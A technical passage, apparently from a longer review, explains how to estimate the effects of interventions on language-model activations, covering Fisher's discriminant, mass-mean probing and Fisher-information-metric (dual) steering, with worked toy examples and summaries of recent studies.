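Scaling neuron j by a factor α close to 1 gives Δ = (α − 1)mⱼvⱼ, so the effect is about (α − 1)mⱼ(vⱼ·∇F). The probe weight θⱼ does not appear in this formula. A single backward pass through the model, as in training, gives the gradient ∇F for a prompt.

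Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared probe coefficients with the effects of interventions on sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Their probes predicted the log-probability of the answer on tasks that included naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. For features chosen by a statistical measure of importance, the median estimated effect of an intervention was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. When they instead chose the features with the largest coefficients, those coefficients were typically more than a hundred times the actual effect of a small change to the feature.

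The signs often disagreed as well. When Guo and colleagues switched off one feature at a time, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. They counted a prediction of zero as a disagreement, so the second range does not mean that the probes usually predicted the wrong direction. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no change from switching off a feature that was active only at earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all tokens avoided most of this problem, but they still overstated the effects overall.

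Guo and colleagues trace the discrepancy to three causes. The first is correlation between activations, as in the example above. The second is that the output may respond nonlinearly, so that the overall trend across prompts differs from the effect of a small change on any one prompt. The third applies to interventions whose size varies between prompts, such as switching a feature off. If the feature is most active on prompts where the output is most sensitive to it, multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity misestimates the average effect.

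More prompts of the same kind may not show how an intervention would change the output. Ordinary prompts only show how the output varies along the combinations of activations they produce, and an intervention can move the activations in a direction outside those combinations. Two models could therefore give the same outputs on every prompt and still respond differently to the intervention.

The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so its estimates can be wrong for large ones. When Guo and colleagues raised features to five times their largest observed activation, most estimates were off by more than half of the estimated effect. At the largest observed activation, the estimates almost always had the right sign. The gradient was also better than probe coefficients for selecting features, because in every model and task, switching off the features with the largest estimated effects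 changed the output on new prompts more than switching off those with the largest coefficients. These were single-answer tasks, so the result may not carry over unchanged to hallucination or sycophancy, which can extend over a whole reply.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, builds a selection method on the same idea. It uses the gradient to estimate the effects of many candidate interventions, adds candidates one at a time until their combined effect is close to the requested change, and then adjusts their strengths together. Because the estimates are approximate, the final step runs the modified model and checks how close the output is to the target, how much the activations have changed, and how far the outputs on unrelated prompts have moved. Zhang also proposes testing whether the opposite intervention reverses the change, whether the effect grows steadily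 with strength, and whether the same intervention works on new prompts. Gemma-3-4B's response to H-Neuron scaling would fail the test of steady growth, since its rate of abandoning correct answers rose and then fell.

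## What is Fisher's discriminant direction?

Fisher's discriminant is the direction along which the averages of two labelled groups of activations are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Ronald Fisher published the method in 1936 to classify biological specimens from several measurements. In a language model, the measurements are the coordinates of the residual stream, and the groups are transcripts with and without a behaviour. The discriminant usually keeps all of its inputs, unlike a sparse probe, which drops most of them. It adjusts the difference between the group averages to account for the spread within each group. Without this adjustment, a coordinate gets a large weight whenever its two averages are far apart, even if it varies so much that the groups overlap heavily.

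### Deriving the direction

Let Δμ be the mean difference and w any candidate direction. The average scores w·h of the two groups differ by w·Δμ. The spread of scores within a group depends on the within-class covariance Σ, a matrix with one row and one column per dimension. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate within a group, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. To compute Σ, a researcher subtracts each group's mean from its activations, pools the results, and takes their covariance. The variance of the scores within a group is then wᵀΣw, the dot product of w with Σw.

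Fisher's criterion divides the squared gap by this variance:

J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum, the gradient of J is zero. Working out the gradient and cancelling common factors gives

Σw = c·Δμ, with c = wᵀΣw / (w·Δμ)

Here c is just a number, and doubling the length of w doesn't change J, so we can set c to 1:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ undoes multiplication by Σ. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, multiplying the mean difference by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry by that coordinate's variance.

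### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. The group means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, so Δμ = (2, 1). The within-class variances are 4 and 0.25, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Then

w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

The mean difference gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second, while the discriminant gives the second coordinate eight times the weight of the first. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 5/(√5 · √16.25) = 0.555, an angle of about 56 degrees.

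If the scores in each group follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, J also determines the AUROC. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one has mean w·Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The probability that this difference is positive is

AUROC = Φ(√(J/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

| Direction | Gap between means | Variance within a group | J | AUROC |
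|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only, (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Second coordinate only, (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 5 | 16.25 | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| Discriminant, (0.5, 4) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.94 |

The mean difference does worse than the second coordinate alone, because it adds a lot of noise from the first.

Dividing by the variance reduces noise but doesn't remove confounding, so it can also favour the wrong feature. Suppose the first coordinate reflects sycophancy itself, and the second reflects a stock phrase in the sycophantic transcripts. The discriminant would mostly detect the phrase, because the phrase makes a small but very consistent difference.

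### When the discriminant is the best classifier

If both groups are Gaussian and have the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC than the discriminant's. The reason is that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an activation h is in the two groups, simplifies to

log [p(h | behaviour) / p(h | no behaviour)] = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h + constant

The squared terms in h cancel because the covariances are equal, so the discriminant ranks examples by the strength of the evidence for the behaviour. If the covariances differ, the squared terms remain and the best boundary between the groups is curved. If the groups differ only in spread, the mean difference is zero and the discriminant cannot separate them.

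Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, assumes that the log-odds of the label are a linear function of h. This assumption is correct when the groups are Gaussian with equal covariance, so with unlimited data the trained probe points in the discriminant's direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023) state this as a theorem in *The Geometry of Truth*, but they fix the length of the probe's weights at one, and the match holds in general only without that restriction.

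With limited data, the two methods can give different directions. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and a probe can separate the training groups perfectly, a logistic probe approaches the maximum-margin direction as its penalty shrinks to zero. This direction leaves the widest possible gap between the groups. It depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, whereas the discriminant uses every example to compute the means and the covariance.

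### Fewer examples than dimensions

The discriminant is hard to compute from a small sample. Sadeghi and Becker estimated a sentiment direction from 1,000 reviews, but the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. Once the two group means have been subtracted, 1,000 examples can vary in at most 998 independent directions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 3,098 others, so inverting Σ would mean dividing by zero. New examples would vary in those directions too, but the sample is too small to measure that variation.

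The standard remedy is to add the same amount of variance, λ, in every direction before inverting:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This formula defines a family of directions, one for each value of λ. When λ is very large, it outweighs the differences in variance, and w(λ) points along the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the correction for variance grows. If Σ has an inverse, w(λ) becomes the discriminant direction at λ = 0.

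If Σ has no inverse, the family approaches a different direction as λ approaches zero. Suppose a third coordinate shows no variance within either group of a small sample, and its means differ by only 0.01. The estimated variances are then 4, 0.25 and 0, and the mean difference is (2, 1, 0.01). At λ = 0.0001, the formula gives roughly (0.5, 4, 100), which is almost entirely the third coordinate. In general, the direction approaches the part of the mean difference that lies in directions where neither group varies. This limit separates the training data perfectly, because every positive example gets one score and every negative example gets another. It may still work on new examples, but it is not Fisher's discriminant.

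Another common fix is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores the directions with zero variance. In the example, it gives (0.5, 4, 0), which is perpendicular to the limit of the regularised family. Two studies could therefore use Fisher's discriminant on the same small dataset and get nearly perpendicular directions, so researchers need to report how they handled the inverse.

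### Choosing the scale of λ

A useful value of λ in one model can be meaningless in another, because the size of activations varies so much. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension:

τ = (sum of the diagonal entries of Σ) / (number of dimensions)

At the layers studied, τ was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so setting λ = 1 would almost erase the covariance correction in Llama and hardly affect it in Gemma.

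The unit also has a natural interpretation. Apart from a change of length, adding λI is the same as replacing Σ with a weighted average,

(1 − γ)Σ + γτI, with γ = λ/(λ + τ)

The second matrix has the same total variance as Σ but spreads it evenly over all dimensions. Statisticians call this weighted combination of the two matrices shrinkage, and the weights are equal when λ = τ.

In the two-dimensional example, τ is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125. The table shows how the direction changes along the family.

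| λ | Second weight divided by first | Cosine with the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 8.00 | 0.555 | 0.94 |
| 0.1τ | 4.55 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| τ | 1.29 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 10τ | 0.59 | 0.998 | 0.82 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.81 |

Any shrinkage lowers the AUROC here because the example assumes we know the true covariance. With an estimated covariance, some shrinkage usually helps, and the researcher has to choose λ on held-out data. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, detection worked best near λ = τ.

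Logistic probes trained with an L2 penalty also belong to this family, at least when the groups are Gaussian with equal covariance. In that case, the training loss without the penalty depends on the weights w only through the groups' average scores and the variance wᵀΣw. With the penalty, training gives a direction of the form (Σ + cI)⁻¹Δμ, where c is positive and grows with the penalty. Strengthening the penalty therefore moves the probe towards the mean difference Δμ.

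### When the two directions nearly coincide

The choice between the discriminant and the mean difference hardly matters when they point in similar directions. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) prove that the two directions are identical exactly when the mean difference is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance Σ, meaning that multiplying it by Σ changes its length but not its direction. This happens when the variance is the same in every direction, or when the mean difference lies along one of the principal axes of the cloud of activations. For example, if the variances along the two coordinate axes are 4 and 0.25, a mean difference of (2, 0) gives a discriminant of (0.5, 0), which points the same way.

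By the lemma, the cosine between the two directions is also at least 1/κ, where the condition number κ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. In the worked example κ = 16, so this bound is about 0.06, far below the actual cosine of 0.555. Kantorovich's inequality gives a stronger bound, 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.47 here.

Pham and colleagues add that regularisation lowers the condition number, so the two directions become strongly correlated unless the variances are extremely uneven. In the example, λ = τ reduces κ from 16 to 2.6 and raises the cosine to 0.90. But the variances can be much more uneven in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. If one direction out of 4,096 holds a tenth of the total variance, its variance is about 410τ. With λ = τ, κ can then be about 411, and even the stronger bound guarantees a cosine of only 0.1. The actual cosine can be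 much higher than the bound, but Sadeghi and Becker measured values between 0.25 and 0.46 at the detection end of their family, so the two directions clearly differ in the models they tested at the amount of regularisation useful for detection.

### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark brought the covariance correction into research on whether language models represent truth. They gave Llama 2 models simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and recorded the residual stream near the end of each statement. Their mass-mean probe comes in two versions:

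p(h) = σ(Δμ·h)

p(h) = σ((Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h)

Here σ is the logistic function from the L1 probe, and the activations are centred so that the boundary lies at a score of zero. The second version is Fisher's discriminant. It is also the mean difference after whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the within-class variance equal to one in every direction. In the worked example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5. The mean difference becomes (1, 2), and its length, √5, is the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

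Marks and Tegmark argue for the probe by pointing out a problem with logistic regression. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature along (0.6, 0.8), and the unrelated feature varies freely among both true and false statements. Because that feature has the same average in both groups, the mean difference points along (1, 0). Logistic regression instead finds (0.8, −0.6), which classifies the statements better because it is perpendicular to the unrelated feature and so is unaffected by it. However, this is not the direction along which the model represents truth.

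The mass-mean probe uses Δμ as the candidate truth direction and Σ⁻¹ to tilt the decision boundary for classification. Marks and Tegmark used the tilted version only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and used the plain mean difference for other datasets. This precaution is sensible because a correction learned from statements about cities may cancel variation that hardly occurs in statements about numbers, and leave other variation in those statements uncorrected.

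The paper's datasets were often too small for the formula as written. One has 1,980 comparisons of numbers, and training on 80% of these gives 1,584 examples, fewer than the 5,120 dimensions of Llama-2-13B's activations. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so some substitute was necessary, but the paper doesn't specify one.

The term "mass-mean probing" has since become common for the version without the covariance correction too. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies mass-mean probing to 25 models and describes the probe as the difference between two means. It lists earlier uses for truthfulness, the plausibility of sentences and political orientation. A paper that reports a mass-mean probe may therefore not have used a covariance.

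### Weights that read a signal and the pattern it makes

Brain researchers had already encountered the difference between a good classifier and the thing it detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a backward model, which recovers a signal from measurements, from a forward model, which describes how the signal produces the measurements. They call the weights of a backward model a filter and those of a forward model a pattern. A device that reads commands from the brain needs the filter, but a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs the pattern, because a filter can give large weights to sensors that pick up only noise.

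In the truth example, the filter is (0.8, −0.6) and the pattern is (1, 0). Truth doesn't affect the second coordinate, but the filter gives it substantial weight only to cancel the unrelated feature in the first. Haufe and colleagues also warn that making a filter sparse doesn't turn it into a pattern. This applies to the L1 probes on neurons, where a neuron may get weight because it helps cancel noise from other neurons.

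To convert a filter into a pattern, one multiplies it by Σₕ, the covariance of the activations over all examples regardless of label. Each entry of the result is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so it shows how that coordinate tends to change as the score rises. For the discriminant, the calculation takes two lines. If π is the share of examples with the behaviour, then

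Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

Σₕw = Δμ + π(1 − π)(Δμ·w)Δμ = [1 + π(1 − π)(Δμ·w)]Δμ

The first line splits the total covariance into variation within the groups and variation between their means. The second uses Σw = Δμ, which holds for the discriminant. The factor in square brackets is a positive number, so the discriminant's pattern points in the same direction as the mean difference. In the worked example with equal-sized groups, this factor is 1 + 0.25 · 5 = 2.25, and the pattern is (4.5, 2.25), which is parallel to (2, 1). The result holds even if the activations aren't Gaussian, but only for the exact discriminant, and regularised or sparse probes generally have other patterns.

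This suggests using the discriminant to detect a behaviour and the mean difference to steer. In the truth example, steering with the filter (0.8, −0.6) adds 1.25 times the truth direction but also subtracts 0.75 times the unrelated feature, while steering along (1, 0) changes only truth. The mean difference also doesn't need an inverse covariance, so a small sample causes less trouble for steering than for detection.

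The argument doesn't prove that the mean difference steers better. The mean difference shows how activations differ between the groups on average, including differences due to confounds. Unlike the Fisher information metric, it contains no information about how later layers respond. In the worked example, either direction can have the larger effect with the same means and covariances. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, a small push along the mean difference has about seven times the effect of an equally long push along the discriminant. If they respond only to the second coordinate, the push along the discriminant has more than twice the effect.

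Sadeghi and Becker tested the prediction by steering along the whole family, and it held more clearly for truthfulness than for sentiment.

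## How does the Fisher information metric choose a steering direction?

The Fisher information metric selects the activation change that achieves a chosen effect while changing the model's output probabilities as little as possible. Unlike the mean difference and the discriminant, it accounts for how the model responds to a change in activation. It is simplest at the last layer, where the activation is one step from the output.

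### Equal distances, unequal effects

In that step, the model multiplies the last activation, h, by a fixed vector γᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary. Leaving out constant terms, the result zᵢ = γᵢ·h is the token's logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "He is my" as an example. Suppose a toy model continues it with "father" (probability 0.6), "friend" (0.3) or "mother" (0.1), and each coordinate of h is the logit of one of these words. Raising the logit of either "father" or "mother" by 0.1 moves h the same distance, but it raises the word's probability by 0.024 for "father" and only 0.009 for "mother".

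KL divergence summarises the whole change in one number. If p is the distribution before the change and p′ the distribution after it,

KL(p‖p′) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A change δ in the activation shifts the logit of token i by sᵢ = γᵢ·δ. Putting the shifted logits into the softmax gives the exact formula

KL = log(Σᵢ pᵢ e^(sᵢ)) − Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ

For small shifts, the first term is approximately the average shift plus half the variance of the shifts, with each token weighted by its probability. The second term subtracts the average, which leaves half the variance. In terms of δ, this is

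KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = Σᵢ pᵢ(γᵢ − γ̄)(γᵢ − γ̄)ᵀ

where γ̄ is the average token vector, again weighted by probability. The matrix G is the Fisher information metric at the last layer. It is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's own probabilities.

In the toy model, raising the logit of "father" by 0.1 gives a shift of 0.1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The variance of this shift is 0.1² · 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.0024, and the KL divergence is about half of that, 0.0012 nats. The table compares this approximation with the exact KL divergence for small and large changes.

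| Change in the logits | ½ δᵀGδ | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| "father" +0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| "mother" +0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.00046 |
| all three +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "father" +3 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| "mother" +3 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Raising all the logits equally doesn't change the output probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For the two large changes, the approximation is too high in one case and too low in the other, and it ranks them in the wrong order. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that the approximation holds for changes near zero, but can be above or below the exact value for larger ones.

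The predicted KL divergence is also accurate for small changes in real models. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared measured and predicted KL divergence 99 times across 11 models, using a version of G for earlier layers. The measured value was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.000.

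### The cheapest change with a given effect

The Fisher metric G measures how much a small change δ in the activation alters the model's output distribution. Let c be a vector such that c·δ measures the wanted effect. For example, making "mother" more likely relative to "father" means raising the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. That logarithm changes by (γ_mother − γ_father)·δ, so c is the difference between the two token vectors. The steering direction is then the δ that minimises ½ δᵀGδ while keeping c·δ equal to a target b.

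At the minimum, no small adjustment that leaves c·δ unchanged can lower the cost. This means that the gradient of the cost, Gδ, must be parallel to c:

Gδ = νc

Here ν is just a number. If G has an inverse, then δ = νG⁻¹c, and the target determines ν:

δ = b · G⁻¹c / (cᵀG⁻¹c)

The vector G⁻¹c is the Fisher-metric direction, and the other factors set the step's length. Half the step's squared length in the Fisher metric is b²/(2cᵀG⁻¹c). *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result for any layer.

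In the toy model, c = (−1, 0, 1), with the words in the order "father", "friend", "mother". G has no inverse because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the equation Gδ = νc still has a solution. Dividing each entry of c by the probability of its word gives (−1/0.6, 0, 1/0.1), or (−1, 0, 6) after rescaling.

Suppose the target is b = 0.35. The Fisher-metric step is (−0.05, 0, 0.3). The usual alternative, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, adds a multiple of c itself, in this case (−0.175, 0, 0.175). Both steps reach the target exactly. The Euclidean step raises the probability of "friend" from 0.300 to 0.325, because "father" loses more probability than "mother" gains. The Fisher-metric step lowers it only to 0.298. The KL divergence is 0.0072 nats for the Euclidean step and 0.0057 for the Fisher-metric step.

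Euclidean steering also depends on the arbitrary scale of the coordinates. Suppose an engineer made one coordinate of h ten times as large and adjusted the token vectors so that the model behaved exactly as before. The entry of c for that coordinate would shrink to a tenth. Adding c would then move the coordinate a tenth as far, and each unit of movement would have a tenth of its former effect, so the total effect through that coordinate would be a hundredth of what it was. The Fisher-metric direction avoids this problem because G changes along with c and the two changes cancel. Park and colleagues call the error in Euclidean steering a type mismatch, because c is a rule for scoring activations and Euclidean steering adds it as if it were an activation.

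### The metric does not identify a behaviour

G depends only on the token vectors and the current probabilities. It doesn't specify a behaviour such as sycophancy or hallucination, so the researcher has to do that by supplying c. One source of c is a contrast between tokens or between whole continuations. Picozzi, for example, uses the gradient of the log-odds of a preferred continuation over a rejected one. Another source is a probe, in which case c holds the probe's weights and c·δ is the change in its score.

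How well the direction targets a behaviour therefore depends on how well c measures that behaviour. If a sycophancy probe actually detects agreement of any kind, the Fisher-metric direction is an efficient way to increase agreement in general, not sycophancy specifically.

The formula G⁻¹c closely resembles Fisher's discriminant direction, Σ⁻¹Δμ, because it maximises a ratio of the same form, (c·δ)²/(δᵀGδ). But the two matrices measure different things:

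| | Discriminant | Fisher-metric direction |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Σ⁻¹Δμ | G⁻¹c |
| Source of the matrix | activations with behaviour labels | the model's output probabilities |
| What the inverse penalises | variation within a group | movement of the output |
| Effect of a new prompt | none | G changes with the probabilities |
| Natural use | detecting the behaviour | changing the output |

How much a coordinate varies between transcripts doesn't determine how strongly it affects the output. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the within-class variances were 4 and 0.25, the mean difference was (2, 1) and the discriminant was (0.5, 4). Suppose the output is sensitive mainly to the second coordinate, so that G is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 4. If c is the mean difference, the Fisher-metric direction is (8, 0.25), about 81 degrees from the discriminant.

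Using the discriminant as c combines the two methods and gives the direction G⁻¹Σ⁻¹Δμ. Steering along this direction raises the discriminant's score while changing the output as little as possible.

### When G has no inverse

A model often assigns nearly all the probability to a few possible next tokens. If there are three, their vectors can vary in at most two independent directions, and G is close to zero in all the others. The activation may have thousands of dimensions, so G is as hard to invert as a covariance estimated from too few examples.

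If c lies in the range of G, the equation Gδ = νc has many solutions with the same value of δᵀGδ, and Wang and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse to choose the shortest. If part of c lies outside that range, the equation has no solution. Park and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle" as the next word. The range of the covariance of those two token vectors does not contain the direction from "father" to "mother".

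The usual remedy is the one for the discriminant, which is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting:

δ ∝ (G + αI)⁻¹c

Here the added term acts as a cost on the length of the step itself.

Suppose that in the toy model "father" has probability 0.7, "friend" has 0.3 and "mother" has almost none. The Euclidean step (−1, 0, 1) lowers "father", but "mother" is so improbable that nearly all the lost probability goes to "friend". With α = 0.005, the regularised step is approximately (−1, −1, 2). It lowers "father" and "friend" while preserving their ratio, and raises "mother" relative to both. After enough of these steps, "mother" is probable enough for G to reflect the contrast. Park and colleagues observed much the same pattern in their experiments, where the first few steps did not align well with the concept but later ones did.

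The identity matrix added for regularisation weights all coordinates equally, so the chosen direction again depends partly on their scale. Picozzi tested this by changing the coordinates of a model's activations without changing its behaviour. He recovered the original direction almost exactly when he transformed the added matrix to match, but the direction changed substantially when he added a fresh identity matrix instead.

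A probe may also read a direction in the activations that has no influence on any likely token. Moving along that direction raises the probe's score with almost no KL divergence, so the formula favours it even though the behaviour stays the same. A very low KL divergence can therefore mean that the intervention did nothing. Using a contrast between two likely tokens instead of a probe avoids this problem, because it defines the effect in terms of the output.

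### Primal and dual coordinates

Since G depends on the current probabilities, it changes as steering proceeds, and a single step along G⁻¹c is accurate only if it is short. Park and colleagues found a way to describe the whole path. They give each output distribution two sets of coordinates. The primal coordinates are the activation h. The dual coordinates are the average token vector under the model's probabilities:

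φ(h) = Σᵢ pᵢγᵢ

In the toy model, the dual coordinates are simply the three probabilities, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

A straight line between two activations passes through different output distributions in primal and dual coordinates. At the midpoint in primal coordinates, the model's token probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities at the two endpoints, so a token stays likely only if it is reasonably likely at both. At the midpoint in dual coordinates, if the conversion back to an activation is exact, the distribution is the plain average of the two, and a token that is likely at either endpoint keeps much of its probability.

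Park and colleagues illustrate this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. They use a caption's vector as h and the vectors for a collection of images as the token vectors. The primal midpoint between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" strongly favoured an image of a black-and-white dog, while the dual midpoint spread the probability over the images that suited either caption.

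Euclidean steering follows a straight line in primal coordinates, h + tc. Dual steering adds the same vector to the dual coordinates:

φ(new h) = φ(h) + tc

The table shows what happens in the toy model if each method continues until "father" and "mother" are equally likely.

| | "father" | "friend" | "mother" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Euclidean steering | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
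| Dual steering | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Dual steering moves probability directly from "father" to "mother". Euclidean steering makes "friend" the most likely word, although "friend" is unrelated to the aim.

Not every point in dual coordinates corresponds to an activation. In the toy model, steering can't take more than 0.6 from the probability of "father", because a probability can't be negative. In general, φ(h) has to stay inside the region spanned by the token vectors. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps in primal coordinates instead of jumping to a point in dual coordinates. A small step Δh changes φ by about GΔh, so moving φ along c requires GΔh = εc for some small number ε. The step Δh that satisfies this equation points in the Fisher-metric direction, so dual steering means following that direction and recomputing G along the way.

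At each step, the program computes the probabilities and G, solves (G + αI)v = c with α = 0.005, and moves h a fixed distance along v. The vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, so the program computes G from only the 20,000 most likely ones, which introduced almost no error in a check. It solves the equation with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that uses only products of G with vectors and so avoids inverting the matrix. 20 iterations were enough.

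### What the theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues prove that, among activations with a given probe score, any that minimises the KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one lies on the dual steering path, so dual steering is optimal in this sense. The proof resembles the derivation of G⁻¹c but needs no approximation. The gradient of the KL divergence is φ(new h) − φ(h), and at the minimum it must be parallel to c.

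The second part of the theorem concerns side effects. Park and colleagues sort the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", and neutral tokens such as "friend". The off-target distribution merges each pair into a single item, so it ignores shifts within a pair. The KL divergence then splits into two terms:

KL = m · (KL within the pairs) + (KL of the off-target distribution)

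where m is the total probability of the paired tokens before steering. In the toy model, both kinds of steering have a first term of 0.198 nats. The second term is 0.014 for Euclidean steering and zero for dual steering. If every activation with a given probe score has the same first term, minimising the total also minimises the second term. Dual steering then has the smallest possible off-target effect for that score.

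This part depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the probe gives the correct probability of the concept for every possible activation, including those that no ordinary text would produce. The second is that the concept separates cleanly from everything else. Wang and colleagues show that the second condition holds exactly when all pairs have the same internal odds, so if "father" is six times as likely as "mother", "uncle" must be six times as likely as "aunt". A toy model with a single pair meets this condition automatically, but a real vocabulary may not.

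The first assumption failed in the experiments. At the same probe score, dual steering usually gave the concept a lower probability than the model gave it on natural text, possibly because part of the movement raised the score through directions with little influence on the output. Park and colleagues note that dual steering can still do better than Euclidean steering when the assumptions fail, but the proof does not cover those cases.

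The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The theorem minimises KL(p‖p′), from the original distribution to the steered one. In the toy model, the reverse, KL(p′‖p), is 0.250 nats for dual steering and 0.236 for Euclidean steering, so Euclidean steering appears less disruptive by that measure. This is because the reverse divergence weights the change within the pairs by their probability after steering, so moving probability away from the pairs lowers the total. Park and colleagues explain the leakage to unrelated tokens in the same way. For small steps, both directions of the divergence have the same approximation, ½ δᵀGδ, so the disagreement disappears.

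### Experiments with verbs and images

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B, using changes of verb form (such as "maintain" to "maintains") and changes from English to French. They collected more than 300 token pairs and took activations from 10,000 passages of web text. They kept a position only if the model's three most likely tokens all belonged to the same side of the contrast and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. For MetaCLIP-2, they used changes of colour or shape in synthetic images and of object in photographs, such as dog to cat.

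The experiments used two mean differences as the steering direction c, one computed in primal coordinates and the other in dual coordinates. Steering along each with both methods continued until the concept's probability reached 0.9999, and side effects were compared at equal concept probability. This is fairer than comparing steps of equal length, where an ineffective step could look harmless. The measured side effects were changes in the total probability of the paired tokens, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, and changes in the ranking of off-target items.

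Dual steering did better on all three measures. In one example, the text ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the aim was to replace verbs such as "maintain" with their third-person forms. Partway through, Euclidean steering gave much of the probability to the word "to", while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In another example, Euclidean steering of the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs at first made an image with both a cat and a dog the top match.

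The advantage was smaller for the mean difference in primal coordinates, the direction researchers usually steer with. For several concepts, Euclidean steering along this direction kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant and the off-target KL divergence low, though it still disturbed the ranking more. Euclidean steering can work well when the paired tokens already have nearly all the probability and c favours them over neutral tokens, because little probability then reaches other tokens.

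The tests also suit dual steering in two ways. The method minimises a KL divergence, and one of the measures is closely related to that divergence. At the selected positions, the model puts most of its probability on tokens that belong to the concept. The results show that dual steering can change a verb form cleanly, but they provide little evidence about behaviours such as sycophancy and hallucination. These behaviours don't have a list of word pairs, and a model can flatter a user in many ways.

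A further limitation is that Park and colleagues steer only at the output layer. Changing the last activation at one position alters the next-token probabilities, but no attention block at a later position reads that activation, so it can influence the rest of the reply only through the chosen token. It cannot, for example, change which facts the model retrieves in its middle layers before it starts to answer. Most of the steering experiments described so far act on earlier layers, whose geometry Park and colleagues leave to future work.

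## Does the metric work in middle layers and over whole answers?

A change to a middle layer passes through many more layers before it reaches the output. The Fisher metric can still measure the change's effect if one accounts for how those layers transform it. For a whole answer, one also has to add up the effect over many tokens.

### Carrying the metric back to a middle layer

Suppose a researcher changes a middle activation by a small vector δ. The layers above turn this into a change of about Jδ in the last activation, where J is their Jacobian. Each entry of J gives the rate at which one coordinate of the last activation changes with one coordinate of the middle activation. If H is the Fisher metric at the last layer, the KL divergence is approximately

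½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

Wang and colleagues call G the pullback metric. The vector c measures the wanted effect at the last layer. At the middle layer it becomes q = Jᵀc, because c·(Jδ) = q·δ. The Fisher-metric direction is then G⁻¹q.

We can add a middle layer with two coordinates to the toy model that gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "friend" 0.3 and "mother" 0.1. Raising the first coordinate by 1 raises the logit of "mother" by 1. Raising the second by 1 raises the logit of "mother" by 1 and that of "friend" by 2. Both coordinates make "mother" more likely relative to "father" at the same rate, so q = (1, 1), and Euclidean steering moves them equally. The matrix G has 0.09 and 0.81 on its diagonal and 0.03 elsewhere, so the Fisher-metric direction is proportional to (13, 1). Steering in this direction mostly changes the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the logit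 of "friend". For the same small effect on the ratio of "mother" to "father", Euclidean steering causes 2.8 times as much KL divergence as Fisher-metric steering.

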